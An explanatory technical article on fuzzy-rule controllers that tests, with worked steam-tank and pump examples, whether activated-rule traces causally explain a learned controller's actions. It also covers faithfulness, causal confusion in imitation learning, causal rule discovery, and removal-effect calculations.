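# Do activated rules explain a learned controller's actions? Reading, auditing and teaching from fuzzy rules

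## How a fuzzy controller computes an action

Fuzzy control runs machines with IF-THEN rules whose conditions can be partly true. It builds on Lotfi Zadeh's 1965 description of fuzzy sets, in which membership can take any degree between 0 and 1. Ebrahim Mamdani and Seto Assilian turned the idea into a controller in 1975. A cement kiln in Denmark ran on fuzzy rules from 1976, and a subway line that opened in Sendai, Japan, in 1987 used them to accelerate and brake its trains. Experts wrote the rules of the early systems by hand.

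Today the rules often come from a training procedure instead, so an engineer who doubts a rule can no longer ask the person who wrote it. People still read trained rules the way they read hand-written ones. They look up which rules were active at some moment and take those rules as the reason for what the machine did. Testing whether trained rules support that reading requires the arithmetic by which rules produce an action.

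### The loop and an example

A controller turns measurements of a system into actions on it. Control engineers call the system the plant, whether it is a boiler, a drone or a simulation of either. Each action changes the plant, and the controller computes its next action from the new measurements, forming a closed loop. The measurements at one moment make up the state. *Explainable Control Framework (XCF) based on Fuzzy Model-Agnostic Explanation* (Yin, Lam and Watson, 2026) uses "controller" for any mapping from states to actions, including a one-line formula or a neural network. In a learned controller, training has set the numbers inside that mapping.

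Take a tank of liquid that steam heats through a valve. The target is 80 °C. The controller receives the temperature and the speed at which it is changing, and its action is the valve opening, from 0 to 100%. Three of its rules matter here:

- Rule A: IF the temperature is slightly low THEN open the valve 50%.
- Rule B: IF the temperature is rising THEN open the valve 40%.
- Rule C: IF the temperature is very low THEN open the valve 80%.

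A working controller would have more rules, such as ones for a tank that is too hot, but only these three are active in the state below. The literature calls the IF part of a rule the antecedent and the THEN part the consequent. "Condition" and "conclusion" mean the same and are easier to tell apart.

### From measurements to a valve position

Each term in a condition, such as "slightly low", has a membership function, a curve that gives the degree to which a measurement fits the term. For this tank, the curve for "slightly low" is a triangle that starts at 0 at the target temperature, peaks at 1 at 5 degrees below target and returns to 0 at 10 degrees below. "Very low" is a ramp that rises from 0 at 3 degrees below target to 1 at 13 degrees below. "Rising" climbs from 0 for a steady temperature to 1 at 2 degrees per minute.

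Suppose the tank is at 75.5 °C and warming by 0.9 °C per minute. It is 4.5 °C too cold, so it counts as slightly low to degree 4.5/5 = 0.9 and as very low to degree 1.5/10 = 0.15. It counts as rising to degree 0.9/2 = 0.45. These values measure how well each word fits the thermometer reading, which is exact, so they are not probabilities.

Working controllers use the same method with more rules. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026) describes a hand-designed fuzzy controller for an underwater robot that follows pipelines. Five triangles cover the robot's error and five cover the error's rate of change. Each pairing has its own rule, so there are 25 rules for each channel of motion.

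Many learned controllers use bell curves (Gaussians) instead of triangles. A bell curve never quite reaches zero, as Hein, Hentschel and colleagues (2017) note in *Particle Swarm Optimization for Generating Interpretable Fuzzy Reinforcement Learning Policies*. Every rule is therefore active in every state, if only slightly, and anyone listing "the active rules" has to pick a cutoff. With triangles, most rules have zero activation in a given state, which is why Araballi, Khan and Mohan (2026), in *Distilling Deep Reinforcement Learning into Interpretable Fuzzy Rules*, expected triangles to give clearer explanations.

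The next step turns degrees into a firing strength, the degree to which a rule's whole condition holds in the present state. Where a condition has several parts joined by AND, the usual method multiplies their degrees. For rule $i$ and measurements $x_1, \dots, x_D$,

$$\alpha_i(x) = \prod_{d=1}^{D} \mu_{i,d}(x_d),$$

where $\mu_{i,d}$ is the membership function that rule $i$ applies to measurement $d$. The tank's rules have one part each, so their firing strengths are simply 0.9, 0.45 and 0.15. Had rule B read "slightly low AND rising", its firing strength would have been 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.405.

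Multiplying the two degrees is a convention, and some designers combine them differently. Taking the smaller one would give 0.45. *Fuzzy Centered Explainable Network for Reinforcement Learning* (Ou, Chang and colleagues, 2023) uses the mean, which would give 0.675. When one part of the condition fails completely, the product is zero but the mean can stay well above zero, so a rule that uses the mean can be active even though part of its text is false of the state.

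A rule's firing share is its firing strength divided by the sum over all rules:

$$w_i(x) = \frac{\alpha_i(x)}{\sum_{j} \alpha_j(x)}.$$

On the tank the sum is 1.5, and the shares are 0.6 for rule A, 0.3 for rule B and 0.1 for rule C. The action is the average of the conclusions, weighted by these shares. This is the Takagi-Sugeno-Kang formula, TSK for short, after the three engineers who developed it in the 1980s. With a constant conclusion $c_i$ for each rule it reads

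$$u(x) = \sum_i w_i(x)\, c_i = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i(x)\, c_i}{\sum_i \alpha_i(x)},$$

and for the valve

$$u = 0.6 \times 50\% + 0.3 \times 40\% + 0.1 \times 80\% = 30\% + 12\% + 8\% = 50\%.$$

In the other common version each conclusion is itself a linear function of the measurements, so that

$$u(x) = \sum_i w_i(x)\, f_i(x), \qquad f_i(x) = a_{i,0} + a_{i,1}x_1 + \dots + a_{i,D}x_D.$$

Yin et al. and Araballi et al. both use this form. Rule A's conclusion might then be "open the valve 41%, plus 2 points for every degree below target". At 4.5 degrees below target this gives 50%, as before, but at any other temperature it gives a different value. A rule with a linear conclusion therefore has no fixed action, and a printout of its value at one moment doesn't show how that value changes with temperature.

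The action changes smoothly, with no threshold between "slightly low" and "very low" and no single rule taking over. If the tank were half a degree colder and everything else the same, the firing strengths would be 1, 0.45 and 0.2, and the valve would open to 50.9%. Because the formula divides by the sum of the firing strengths, strengths of 0.09, 0.045 and 0.015 would give the same shares and the same 50%, although no rule's condition would hold to even a tenth. Someone who records only the shares therefore cannot tell a state that the rules fit well from one that they barely cover.

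In a Mamdani system, the older kind, each rule's conclusion is a fuzzy set such as "wide open". The system caps each set at its rule's firing strength, merges the capped sets and typically takes the centre of gravity of the merged shape as the action. In *Interpretable Fuzzy Inference for UAV Target Tracking Using Bounding-Box Geometry*, Ahmari, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026) built a Mamdani and a TSK system on the same 27 conditions to estimate how far a drone should turn towards a ground vehicle. They treat the Mamdani version as the readable baseline and the TSK version as the precise one.

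A rule trace is the list of rules active at one moment, with their firing strengths or shares. For the tank at 75.5 °C it looks like this:

| Rule | Condition | Firing strength | Firing share | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | slightly low | 0.90 | 0.6 | 50% |
| B | rising | 0.45 | 0.3 | 40% |
| C | very low | 0.15 | 0.1 | 80% |
| **Action** | | | | **50%** |

The shares are weights in an average. A rule's removal effect, which is how far the valve would move if that rule were missing, takes a separate calculation.

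### How training produces the rules

Training can set the positions and widths of the membership functions and the rules' conclusions. The most common method uses gradients to adjust each number in the direction that improves the result, and adjusts it more when it has more influence on the output. For a constant conclusion, that influence is the rule's firing share, since $\partial u / \partial c_i = w_i$. Raising rule B's conclusion by one point therefore moves the valve by 0.3 points. *Fuzzy Explainable Continual Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Navigation* (Qin and Zhao, 2026) uses this property to protect old learning, because a rule that is hardly active in a state hardly changes when the system trains on that state.

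In reinforcement learning, improvement is defined by a reward, a number that the controller collects as it acts by trial and error. Shankar, Louw and Cohen (2025), in *On-Policy Optimization of ANFIS Policies Using Proximal Policy Optimization*, trained fuzzy controllers this way on CartPole, a standard simulation in which a cart moves left or right to keep a hinged pole upright and earns one point per time step, up to 500. Their training method, PPO, limits how far a single update can change the controller. All four of their runs, each from a different random starting point, reached 500 within 20,000 to 40,000 updates. The scores of two runs wavered around update 50,000, but all four runs scored 500 after 100,000 updates.

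These controllers have only 16 rules, but the rules are hard to interpret because the controllers are neuro-fuzzy. A neural network first turns the four measurements into 127 features, and the rules' conditions apply to those features, so no rule has a condition like "IF the pole leans left". The design comes from *Reinforcement learning with Takagi-Sugeno-Kang fuzzy systems*, where Zander, van Oostendorp and Bede (2023) concede that "we cannot see exactly what inputs the rules are related to". Their CartPole controller has 17,407 trainable numbers, nearly as many as the plain neural network they compared it with.

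Smaller rule sets, without a network in front, have been harder to train by gradients. *Distilling Deep RL Models Into Interpretable Neuro-Fuzzy Systems* (2022) describes an attempt to replace the neural network with a few fuzzy rules on three benchmark tasks. Rules trained directly failed to learn a satisfactory policy on any of the tasks, but rules trained to imitate a network that had already mastered the task did much better. Zander and colleagues had more success by starting with hand-tuned rules about distances and angles, for a competition built on the arcade game Asteroids. They tested slightly altered conclusions in the game and moved the rules part of the way towards the best-scoring alteration. The gain over the hand-tuned version was small, but the adjusted rules won the competition, and their conditions still referred to things a player could see.

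An older method finds rules without using gradients or running on the real plant. Hein and colleagues trained neural networks on recorded data to predict what a plant would do next, then searched for good rules on that simulation. Their search method, particle swarm optimization, keeps many candidate rule sets and moves each one towards the best positions that it and its neighbours have found so far. Two rules were enough to balance a pole on a cart, and four were enough for the harder task of swinging the pole up first. Each rule has a centre and a width for each of the four measurements and one constant conclusion, so a two-rule controller has 19 numbers, including one that sets the slope of a final limiter on the output. That is few enough for a person to study, and the researchers report that "with some time for consideration" they could follow their simplest controller's output in each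 state they looked at.

Their method can produce rules that reflect errors in the simulation. When the simulation was built from only 1,000 or 10,000 recorded steps of pole balancing, it wrongly allowed the cart to recover from a failure. The search found rules that exploited this error, so they did well in the simulation but badly on the true dynamics. It took 100,000 steps of data to get rules that worked. The faulty rules were just as short and readable as the good ones.

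People can sometimes demonstrate a task for which nobody can write down a suitable reward. *Integrating AIRL-Based Reward Estimation into a Control Method Using Fuzzy Inference* (Ishihara, 2026) estimates the reward from demonstrations while the fuzzy controller trains. The task is to drive a car at a set distance behind another. A person solved 580 such problems by manual control, and training then pushed the controller towards states in which its membership functions took the same values as in the demonstrations. Over 20 training runs, the controllers solved an average of 98.1% of the 580 problems, compared with 98.3% for an earlier version with a hand-designed reward. With a more conventional way of estimating the reward, controllers solved 72.1%, and training took about fifteen times as many passes through the problems.

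Ishihara's experiment used four of 20 possible rules, chosen by hand, such as full acceleration when the gap is long and the car is slow. Training changed only the four membership functions, each a small neural network. The rules therefore kept their wording, but the meanings of words such as "long" and "slow" changed. The rules have fuzzy conclusions and together assign a probability to each pedal position. After training, the controller applies the expected value of this distribution rather than the TSK average.

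### Native and surrogate rules

In all these systems except Qin and Zhao's and the explainers of Yin and Araballi, the rules produce the output that the system uses. When that output is an action, the rules are native, meaning that nothing would drive the plant without them. Researchers call this intrinsic explanation, or describe the controllers as interpretable by design.

Surrogate rules are fuzzy rules fitted afterwards to imitate another controller, usually a neural network, that runs the plant. Yin and colleagues fit them to controllers of any kind. They sample states from the region a user cares about, record the controller's action in each, and train TSK rules until the squared difference between the rules' output and the recorded actions is small. The user then reads the rules, but the original controller still chooses the actions. The rules still have firing shares, but these are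 weights in calculating the imitation's output, which the plant never receives. Fidelity, meaning how closely the imitation matches the original controller, is therefore a concern for surrogate rules but not for native ones.

Rules are native if they compute the action, whatever their history. The fuzzy rules from 2022 learned by imitating a neural network, but they are native when they perform the benchmark tasks themselves. Qin and Zhao's rules were part of the system from the beginning, but they are not native in this sense because a neural network chooses the robot's movements. The rules estimate how good an action is, which guides the training, so a trace of them would explain that estimate and not the robot's choice of movement.

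### The claim

Most people who build such systems treat the trace as the reason for the action without arguing for it. Zhang, Wagner and Garibaldi, in *Counterfactual rule generation for fuzzy rule-based classification systems*, describe the usual explanation of a fuzzy system's output as the set of rules that fired for the input. To keep the explanation short, they then keep only the rule with the highest firing strength, which they call the factual rule. In the tank example this is rule A, and its conclusion, 50%, matches what the valve did. Araballi and colleagues turn the same preference for explanations dominated by one rule into a measure. They add up the squares of the firing shares and treat a higher sum as a more focused explanation. The tank scores 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46, and a single active rule would score 1.

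Others put the claim in causal terms. *ReForge* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes fuzzy rules for choosing among video-streaming algorithms. It claims that "every decision can be traced to its cause", meaning the highest-scoring rule or a mechanism that overrode the rules. This claim is better founded for ReForge than it would be for a TSK controller, because in ReForge the highest score selects the algorithm outright, without averaging the rules. For native rules in general, Ou and colleagues argue that requiring an agent to operate on fuzzy rules guarantees transparent explanations, and they explain single decisions by the rules' firing strengths and conclusions.

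Researchers disagree about whether activated rules explain a controller's action. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) lists among the limits of its own audit method that "trace replay does not imply causal explanation". But supporters have a serious argument, which Özcan, Friedrich and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center state most clearly in *Enhancing Trust in Human-AI Interaction Through Explainable Decision Support Systems* (2025). They propose fuzzy rules, tuned by reinforcement learning, for planning drone swarm missions; studies with operators are still to come. They argue that explanations of black-box systems may not reflect how the system actually decided. Their own explanations come from the same rules that make the decision, so operators can understand "not only what decisions are made but why they are made". By that reasoning, an operator who reads the tank's log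 learns why the valve is half open: mainly because the temperature is slightly low, less because it is rising, and a little because it is very low.

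## What a causal reason for an action can mean

Someone who asks why the steam valve is half open could be asking which parts of the controller affected the valve's position (the controller question), what in the tank made half open a suitable setting (the plant question), or why training produced a rule that opens the valve 50% when the tank is slightly cold (the training question). A rule trace helps a good deal with the controller question but very little with the other two.

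### Three questions in one "why"

All three are about causes, and the same test applies to each. X is a cause of Y if Y changes when someone sets X to a different value and leaves everything else alone. Such a deliberate change is called an intervention and is usually written $do(X)$.

Setting a variable can have a different result from observing it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. In recordings of the drive, the driver is almost always braking when the light is on, so $p(\text{brake} \mid \text{light on})$ is close to 1. But switching the light on by hand would not make the driver brake, so $p(\text{brake} \mid do(\text{light on}))$ is no higher than $p(\text{brake} \mid do(\text{light off}))$.

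Auditors ask the controller question when they check what a controller acted on. They can answer it by intervening on the program, which means changing a reading or a rule and recomputing the action. When the tank was at 75.5 °C and warming by 0.9 °C per minute, its valve stood at 50%. If an auditor sets the temperature reading to the 80 °C target and keeps the rate, only rule B stays active and the valve goes to 40%. If the auditor keeps the temperature and sets the rate to zero, the valve opens to 54.3%. The warming therefore reduced the valve opening by 4.3 percentage points, although rule B appears in the trace as an instruction to open the valve 40%. The auditor has to calculate this effect from the numbers in the trace.

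Operators ask the plant question because they have to judge whether an action suits the plant and may have to take over by hand. Answering it requires evidence from the physics of the plant or from experiments on it, such as changing the inflow of cold liquid and watching the temperature. A trace contains no such evidence. If the thermometer read ten degrees too low, the liquid would be at 85.5 °C, but the trace would be the same.

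The training question is for designers, who can change the data, the reward or the simulation. They answer it by examining the training record and by retraining with something changed. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot that had to pull a book off a shelf, using a different motion if another book lay on top of it. In the demonstrations, the horizontal pull coincided with a white background, and the robot learned that association. It succeeded in only 44% of tests, often pulling horizontally and bringing down the book on top. A method called Cupid traced the failures to the demonstrations that paired the horizontal pull with the white background, and success rose to 84% after the researchers rebalanced the data. A rival method that compared failed states with successful ones seems to have attributed the failures to the stacked book. A rule trace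 could not have identified the cause, because it doesn't record which training examples shaped a rule.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

The German Aerospace Center's researchers are largely right about a controller's native rules. The trace of those rules records the computation itself, which surrogate rules cannot do, however closely they imitate a neural network.

The standard terms come from research on language models. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if it convinces people. An explanation can be either without the other. They worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful, such as when a judge mistakes a convincing explanation of a reoffending prediction for the model's actual reasoning.

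They argue that people's ratings of an explanation measure its plausibility, not its faithfulness, because anyone who could judge faithfulness by eye would already understand the model. An explanation that helps users perform better isn't necessarily faithful either. They give the example of a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with the highlights, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system works.

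Jacovi and Goldberg also reject the argument from design. They write that a model's inherent interpretability is "merely a claim that needs to be verified before it can be trusted". Their example is attention, the set of weights by which a language model combines information from different words. Researchers had treated these weights as built-in explanations until later studies cast doubt on that reading. Firing shares, like attention weights, are actually used to compute the output. The TSK formula is far simpler than a language model, so less can go wrong between the weight and the output, but someone still has to check that the rule's words match what the rule computes.

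They expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, because an explanation simplifies the model and so must be wrong about some inputs. They would rather ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which inputs. Their argument doesn't apply to a complete trace of native rules, which loses nothing, but it does apply to a trace cut down to its strongest rule. Such a trace would leave out 40% of the weight for the tank, and nothing for a state with one active rule.

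Readers can also misunderstand a faithful explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2021), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, distinguish causal attribution, which concerns what produced a behaviour, from social attribution, which concerns what people take it to mean. Someone who reads "because the temperature is slightly low" may well suppose that the controller has a heating engineer's reasons, but a learned rule can produce the same action for reasons no engineer would accept.

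### A rule keyed to the wrong measurement

Suppose that a pump now sends cold liquid through the tank continuously, and that a controller sets the steam valve from the pump alone. More flow needs more steam. Nobody installed a flow meter, but the logs contain the current drawn by the pump's motor, which in normal running is 1 ampere for every 5 litres per minute. Training on those logs produces two rules:

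- Rule D: IF the pump current is high THEN open the valve 70%.
- Rule E: IF the pump current is low THEN open the valve 20%.

"High" rises from 0 at 10 amperes to 1 at 20 amperes, and "low" falls from 1 to 0 over the same range. At 18 amperes the firing strengths are 0.8 and 0.2, so the valve opens to 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%. This is the right setting for the actual flow, which is 90 litres per minute.

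Then a bearing in the pump begins to seize. The motor works harder and moves less liquid, so the current stays at 18 amperes while the flow drops to 50 litres per minute. The right setting is now 20%, but the controller still opens the valve to 60%, and the tank overheats. Temperature rules running alongside these would reduce the valve opening, but only after the liquid had become too hot.

The trace is identical before and after the fault, and both times it is a correct answer to the controller question. Setting the current reading to 10 amperes would move the valve to 20%, whereas changing the flow and holding the current would leave the valve where it is. The trace was always a wrong answer to the plant question, because current never cooled the tank. The rule worked only because current and flow rose and fell together. The answer to the training question is that they did so on every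 day in the logs.

A rule based on flow would have fitted those logs equally well, so testing the controller on more of the same data could not have revealed the problem. *CIVIL* (2025) describes the same problem for a robot that learns to pick up a cup. If the cup always stands next to a bowl in training, the robot can infer the cup's position from the bowl and still succeed every time.

In imitation learning, a network learns to reproduce an expert's recorded actions. It can come to rely on something that predicts those actions but isn't the reason for them, which researchers call causal confusion. To study this, De Haan and colleagues took standard simulated tasks and added the previous action to what the network could observe. Experts often repeat actions, so the previous action predicts the next one well without causing it. All the networks predicted unseen expert actions with almost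 no error. But when they had to act for themselves, those that received the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the others, or never did as well. In the video game Pong, they matched the expert's recorded moves better than the other networks did but scored worse.

De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in earlier results on simulated driving. Networks given the car's recent path predicted the demonstrations better but averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for networks without it, though both figures varied widely. As a remedy, they trained a network that could work with any subset of its inputs, tried different subsets in the task and kept the subset that earned the most reward. On two of the simpler tasks this took tens of trial runs.

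Later researchers narrowed the problem or looked for easier interventions. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals only with the previous action, which makes a simpler method possible. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) varies the state in which a task starts to find the confusing inputs and hide them from the network. The closest parallel to the pump is in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026), where a simulated four-legged robot crosses a windy maze with a compass that the wind disturbs. Ordinary imitation treats the compass reading as the robot's heading, and the robot turns into walls when the wind changes. Methods that leave out the compass learn to cross the maze using position, joint angles and velocities.

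Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, call this problem "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem". They kept a large robot controller fixed and trained a small network to add corrections, using moments when a person took over. The correction to learn is the person's action minus the large controller's action. If the small network also receives the large controller's action as input, it can cancel that action, and must then learn the person's entire action from a few examples. In a simulated task of placing a soft pad, the large controller alone succeeded 57.5% of the time. Corrections raised the success rate to 95%, but it fell to 40% when the small network also received the large controller's action.

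Learning from reward doesn't prevent causal confusion either. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes agents trained by reinforcement learning to use web search for factual questions and a Python interpreter for mathematics. The factual questions in training carried a tag. When the researchers attached the tag to a mathematics question, the agent searched the web. More data helps only if it introduces the relevant variation, according to *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026). For example, another thousand days of logs from a healthy pump would not change rule D.

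None of these experiments used fuzzy rules, but the confusion arises from the data, so rules trained on the same data could learn it too. Rule D names the pump current in plain words, so an engineer who knows the pump could object to the rule before the bearing fails. The same dependence would be much harder to spot inside a neural network.

### Building rules from causes

In *Explain the world*, Zhang, Wagner and Garibaldi want fuzzy rules that answer the plant question. They argue that methods for learning rules use any correlations that make the output accurate, so the rules describe what the system does and not necessarily the process it models. Readers easily miss the difference because, as Zhang and Wagner point out in *Generating locally relevant explanations using causal rule discovery*, the IF-THEN form suggests that the condition causes the conclusion.

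Their method, MABLAR, removes misleading inputs before any rule exists. It has four steps:

1. An algorithm draws a causal graph of the recorded variables, with arrows from causes to effects. Zhang and colleagues use the PC algorithm, which starts with a link between every pair of variables and deletes a link if the two are statistically independent once other variables are taken into account. A second algorithm, ANM, chooses the direction of any arrow that PC leaves open.
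2. The graph gives the Markov blanket of the target, the variable that the rules are to predict. The blanket consists of the target's direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. Given these, no other variable adds information about the target.
3. The method discards every variable outside the blanket. A stricter version, MABLAR-CD, keeps only the direct causes.
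4. An ordinary rule learner generates fuzzy rules from what remains.

Which version to use depends on the purpose. Symptoms help a doctor diagnose a disease, but a rule about what causes the disease should leave them out because they are its effects.

The researchers first tested the method on artificial data with seven inputs, of which two directly caused the target. They used two rule learners, the classic Wang-Mendel algorithm and the more compact FURIA:

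| Inputs kept | Wang-Mendel rules | Wang-Mendel accuracy | FURIA rules | FURIA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 323.8 | 79.7% | 7.6 | 80.0% |
| Markov blanket, as found | 188.8 | 80.0% | 5.4 | 80.2% |
| Direct causes only | 9 | 81.4% | 4.6 | 80.6% |

The rule counts are averages over five splits of the data. The differences in accuracy are about the same size as the variation between splits, so the fall from 324 rules to 9 is the more convincing result. The algorithms also made a mistake, returning six variables when the true Markov blanket contained two.

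In a second test, the researchers changed the equations linking the inputs to one another but left the target's equation alone, much as the failing bearing does in the pump example. Rules learned from all the inputs became much less accurate, while rules based on direct causes did not, and Wang-Mendel rules from the six-variable blanket fell in between. This is good evidence that causal rules stay accurate when the correlations between inputs change, provided the algorithm has found the right causes, as it had for the stricter, direct-cause rules.

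Ordinary rule learning had the highest accuracy on ten of 17 public data sets, and a causal version had the highest on the other seven. Cutting the inputs from 40 to 11 raised the accuracy of Wang-Mendel rules from 33% to 76% on the waveform data, but cutting them from 16 to 2 lowered it from 91% to 38% on the dry bean data. On nine data sets the graph showed no direct cause of the target, so the stricter causal version had nothing to build rules from. These tests used held-out parts of the same data, in which misleading correlations still hold, so they don't measure how well causal rules work when those correlations change.

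In diabetes data from Pima Indian women, the algorithms found that glucose causes diabetes and that diabetes causes a high body mass index. Medical research supports the reverse: a high body mass index is a risk factor for diabetes, and raised glucose is a result. Both directions imply the same statistical independences, so PC cannot tell them apart. A rule from the stricter version would present a symptom as a cause. Of the three direct causes it found, only family history was a recognised risk factor. The researchers recommend treating such causal links as suggestions for experts to check by experiment.

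Zhang and Wagner extended the method to outcomes with several possible causes. Flu and COVID-19 both cause fever, but a doctor explains a patient's fever by the infection the patient has. Their version builds a separate set of rules for each causal path to the target. It scores each path by the strength of its arrows, giving less weight to arrows farther from the target. It then multiplies this score by the firing strength of the path's best-matching rule. The rule with the highest product determines the output and serves as the explanation.

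On five data sets, accuracy ranged from much higher than that of ordinary Wang-Mendel rules (92% against 75% for wine) to much lower (67% against 97% for iris flowers, where the graph had missed a relevant measurement). For breast tumours it was slightly higher, at 84% against 81%. But the tumour graph has an arrow from BI-RADS, the radiologist's assessment score, to the patient's age. A score can't change someone's age, so explanations that follow that arrow are wrong about the world even when the prediction is right.

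The tumour example also shows why explanations need intervention tests. The winning rule for one patient didn't include age, and Zhang and Wagner conclude that the system had not used age in the prediction. But for a younger patient with otherwise identical readings, the winning rule did include age. Both patients got the same prediction, but age had determined which rule won.

### Why not another output?

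People often want to know why a system did one thing and not another. Zhang and colleagues use counterfactual rules to find how the inputs would have to change to give the other output. They build rules from the Markov blanket and call the strongest one the factual rule. Among the rules with a different conclusion, they look for the one whose fuzzy sets overlap most with the factual rule's. The explanation then gives how each input would have to change to reach the value that best fits this second rule.

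They tried this on 100 iris flowers of two species. The Markov blanket left out sepal width, so the explanations changed three inputs, compared with four for a method based on correlation. The average size of the change, measured as a sum of squares, was 0.64, compared with 0.74 for the correlation method. The changes produced the other species every time with both methods. The numbers in their worked example need correcting. Their formula gives a rise in petal length of 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the printed explanation gives 0.0151.

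The researchers argue that changing an input with no causal link to the target will have no effect on the output. This conflates the question about the controller with the question about the plant. Their example is a classifier that told enemy tanks from friendly ones by the weather, because all the photographs of enemy tanks were taken on overcast days. Editing the sky would change the classifier's answer but not which army the tank belonged to. An auditor needs the explanation that mentions the sky, because it exposes the fault. If the explanation left out the weather while the classifier still used it, the explanation would be more plausible but less faithful.

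For the pump, a contrastive explanation would be that the valve is at 60% rather than 20% because the current is 18 amperes rather than 10. That is true of the controller, but an operator still wouldn't know which setting the tank needs. TSK controllers also average their rules, so making the contrasting rule the strongest does not ensure that the action matches that rule's conclusion.

### Applying causal rules to a controller

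Zhang's doctoral thesis, *Explain the world* (2025), brings these methods together with a Python library for classification problems. Anyone using them on a controller would first need to choose the target carefully. If the target is the controller's own action, its direct causes are the readings the controller uses, so a perfect causal graph for the pump controller would point to the current. Answering the plant question requires a target in the plant, such as the heat the tank needs.

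The flow also has to be in the data, so that PC can find that current adds nothing once the flow is known, and discard it. Without the flow, current and heat demand stay correlated whatever else the algorithm takes into account, and the graph links them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that missing variables can produce false causal links. PC also requires statistical dependence to follow the causal graph, and ANM requires each effect to be a function of its causes plus independent noise. Zhang and Wagner's version requires that function to be linear and the noise to be non-Gaussian.

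Control adds a loop, because the valve affects the temperature and the temperature affects the valve. Causal graphs allow no loops, so an engineer has to treat each variable at each moment as a separate node. De Haan and colleagues tested the kind of independence check that PC relies on, using demonstrations from a control task in which a simulated car rocks back and forth to get up a hill. The two measurements that guided the expert shared 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information with the expert's action, and the irrelevant previous action shared 0.65. Once they took the preceding state and action into account, all three values fell below 0.03 bits, so by that check nothing caused the expert's actions.

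The check failed because the simulation computes each state exactly from the one before, so the present state adds no information to the past states. Disturbances in a real plant would make this link less exact, but much of a smoothly running plant's state still follows from its recent past. De Haan and colleagues conclude that finding the causes requires intervention. For the tank, that could mean changing the flow while holding the pump current steady, then measuring how much steam is needed to keep the liquid at 80 °C.

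## Measuring what each activated rule did to the action

Experiments on a running plant take time and can do damage. Experiments on a controller are nearly free, because anyone who has its rules can change one and recompute the action. For native rules that use the TSK average, testing a single action takes four steps:

1. Take the state from the log, and list each active rule's firing share and its conclusion in that state.
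2. Multiply each share by its conclusion. The result is the rule's contribution, and the contributions should add up to the logged action.
3. Delete one rule, rescale the other shares so that they add up to 1 again, and recompute the action. Put the rule back and do the same for the next one.
4. Raise one rule's conclusion by a fixed amount, leave everything else alone, and recompute. Repeat for each rule.

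If the contributions don't add up to the logged action, something besides the rules affected it, such as a manual override or a limiter on the output.

### Contributions

When the tank's valve stood at 50%, rule A (slightly low, open 50%) had a share of 0.6, rule B (rising, open 40%) had 0.3 and rule C (very low, open 80%) had 0.1. Their contributions were 30, 12 and 8 percentage points. The fuzzy literature uses "contribution" in the same sense. *Quantification of sand fraction from seismic attributes using Neuro-Fuzzy approach* (2015) describes ANFIS, a common way of arranging a TSK system as a trainable network, in which one layer computes each rule's contribution and the next adds them up.

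Contributions add up to the whole action, but they depend on where the scale starts. Suppose the same controller gave its output as how far to close the valve. The three conclusions would become 50%, 60% and 20%, and the contributions would be 30, 18 and 2. The valve would be in the same position, but rule C's contribution would have fallen from 8 points to 2.

This happens because a rule's contribution is measured against a conclusion of zero. Rule A's 30 points are how far the valve opening would drop if someone changed the rule's conclusion to "open the valve 0%" and kept its share the same. Zero may be a sensible baseline for a steering angle, where it means straight ahead, but it is fairly arbitrary for a valve.

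A rule whose conclusion is zero always has a contribution of zero, even when it changes the action. For example, a safety rule that closes the valve when the pressure is high might be active with a share of 0.5, alongside a rule that opens the valve 60%. The valve then opens 30%. The safety rule's contribution is 0 and the other rule's is 30, although the valve would open 60% without the safety rule.

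### Deleting a rule

The removal effect avoids this problem by comparing the action with what the remaining rules would have produced. Write $y$ for the action, and $w_k$ and $c_k$ for the share and conclusion of the rule to delete. The other rules' contributions add up to $y - w_k c_k$ and their shares add up to $1 - w_k$. Rescaling those shares gives the new action:

$$y_{-k} = \frac{y - w_k c_k}{1 - w_k}.$$

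The removal effect is the action with the rule minus the action without it:

$$y - y_{-k} = \frac{y(1 - w_k) - y + w_k c_k}{1 - w_k} = \frac{w_k\,(c_k - y)}{1 - w_k}.$$

A positive value means that the rule raised the action. For rule B the value is 0.3 × (40 − 50)/0.7 = −4.3 points, so the valve would have opened to 54.3% without it. For rule C it is 0.1 × (80 − 50)/0.9 = +3.3 points. For rule A it is zero, because its conclusion equals the action. Deleting rule A would therefore leave the valve at 50%, even though it has the highest firing share and many explanations would present it as the reason for the 50%.

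The same formula can be written as $w_k(c_k - y_{-k})$, so a rule's removal effect is its share multiplied by the difference between its conclusion and the average of the other rules. Rules B and C average (12 + 8)/0.4 = 50%, which is also rule A's conclusion, so rule A's removal effect is zero.

When conclusions are linear, $c_k$ is the value of the conclusion in that state. If a limiter follows the average, as in Hein and colleagues' controllers, an auditor also has to pass the recomputed average through the limiter. A valve that is already fully open may stay fully open even when deleting a rule changes the average substantially.

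### Which test answers which question

The tests rank the tank's rules differently:

| Test | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing share | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Contribution (points) | 30 | 12 | 8 |
| Removal effect (points) | 0 | −4.3 | +3.3 |
| Movement when the conclusion rises by 10 points | +6 | +3 | +1 |

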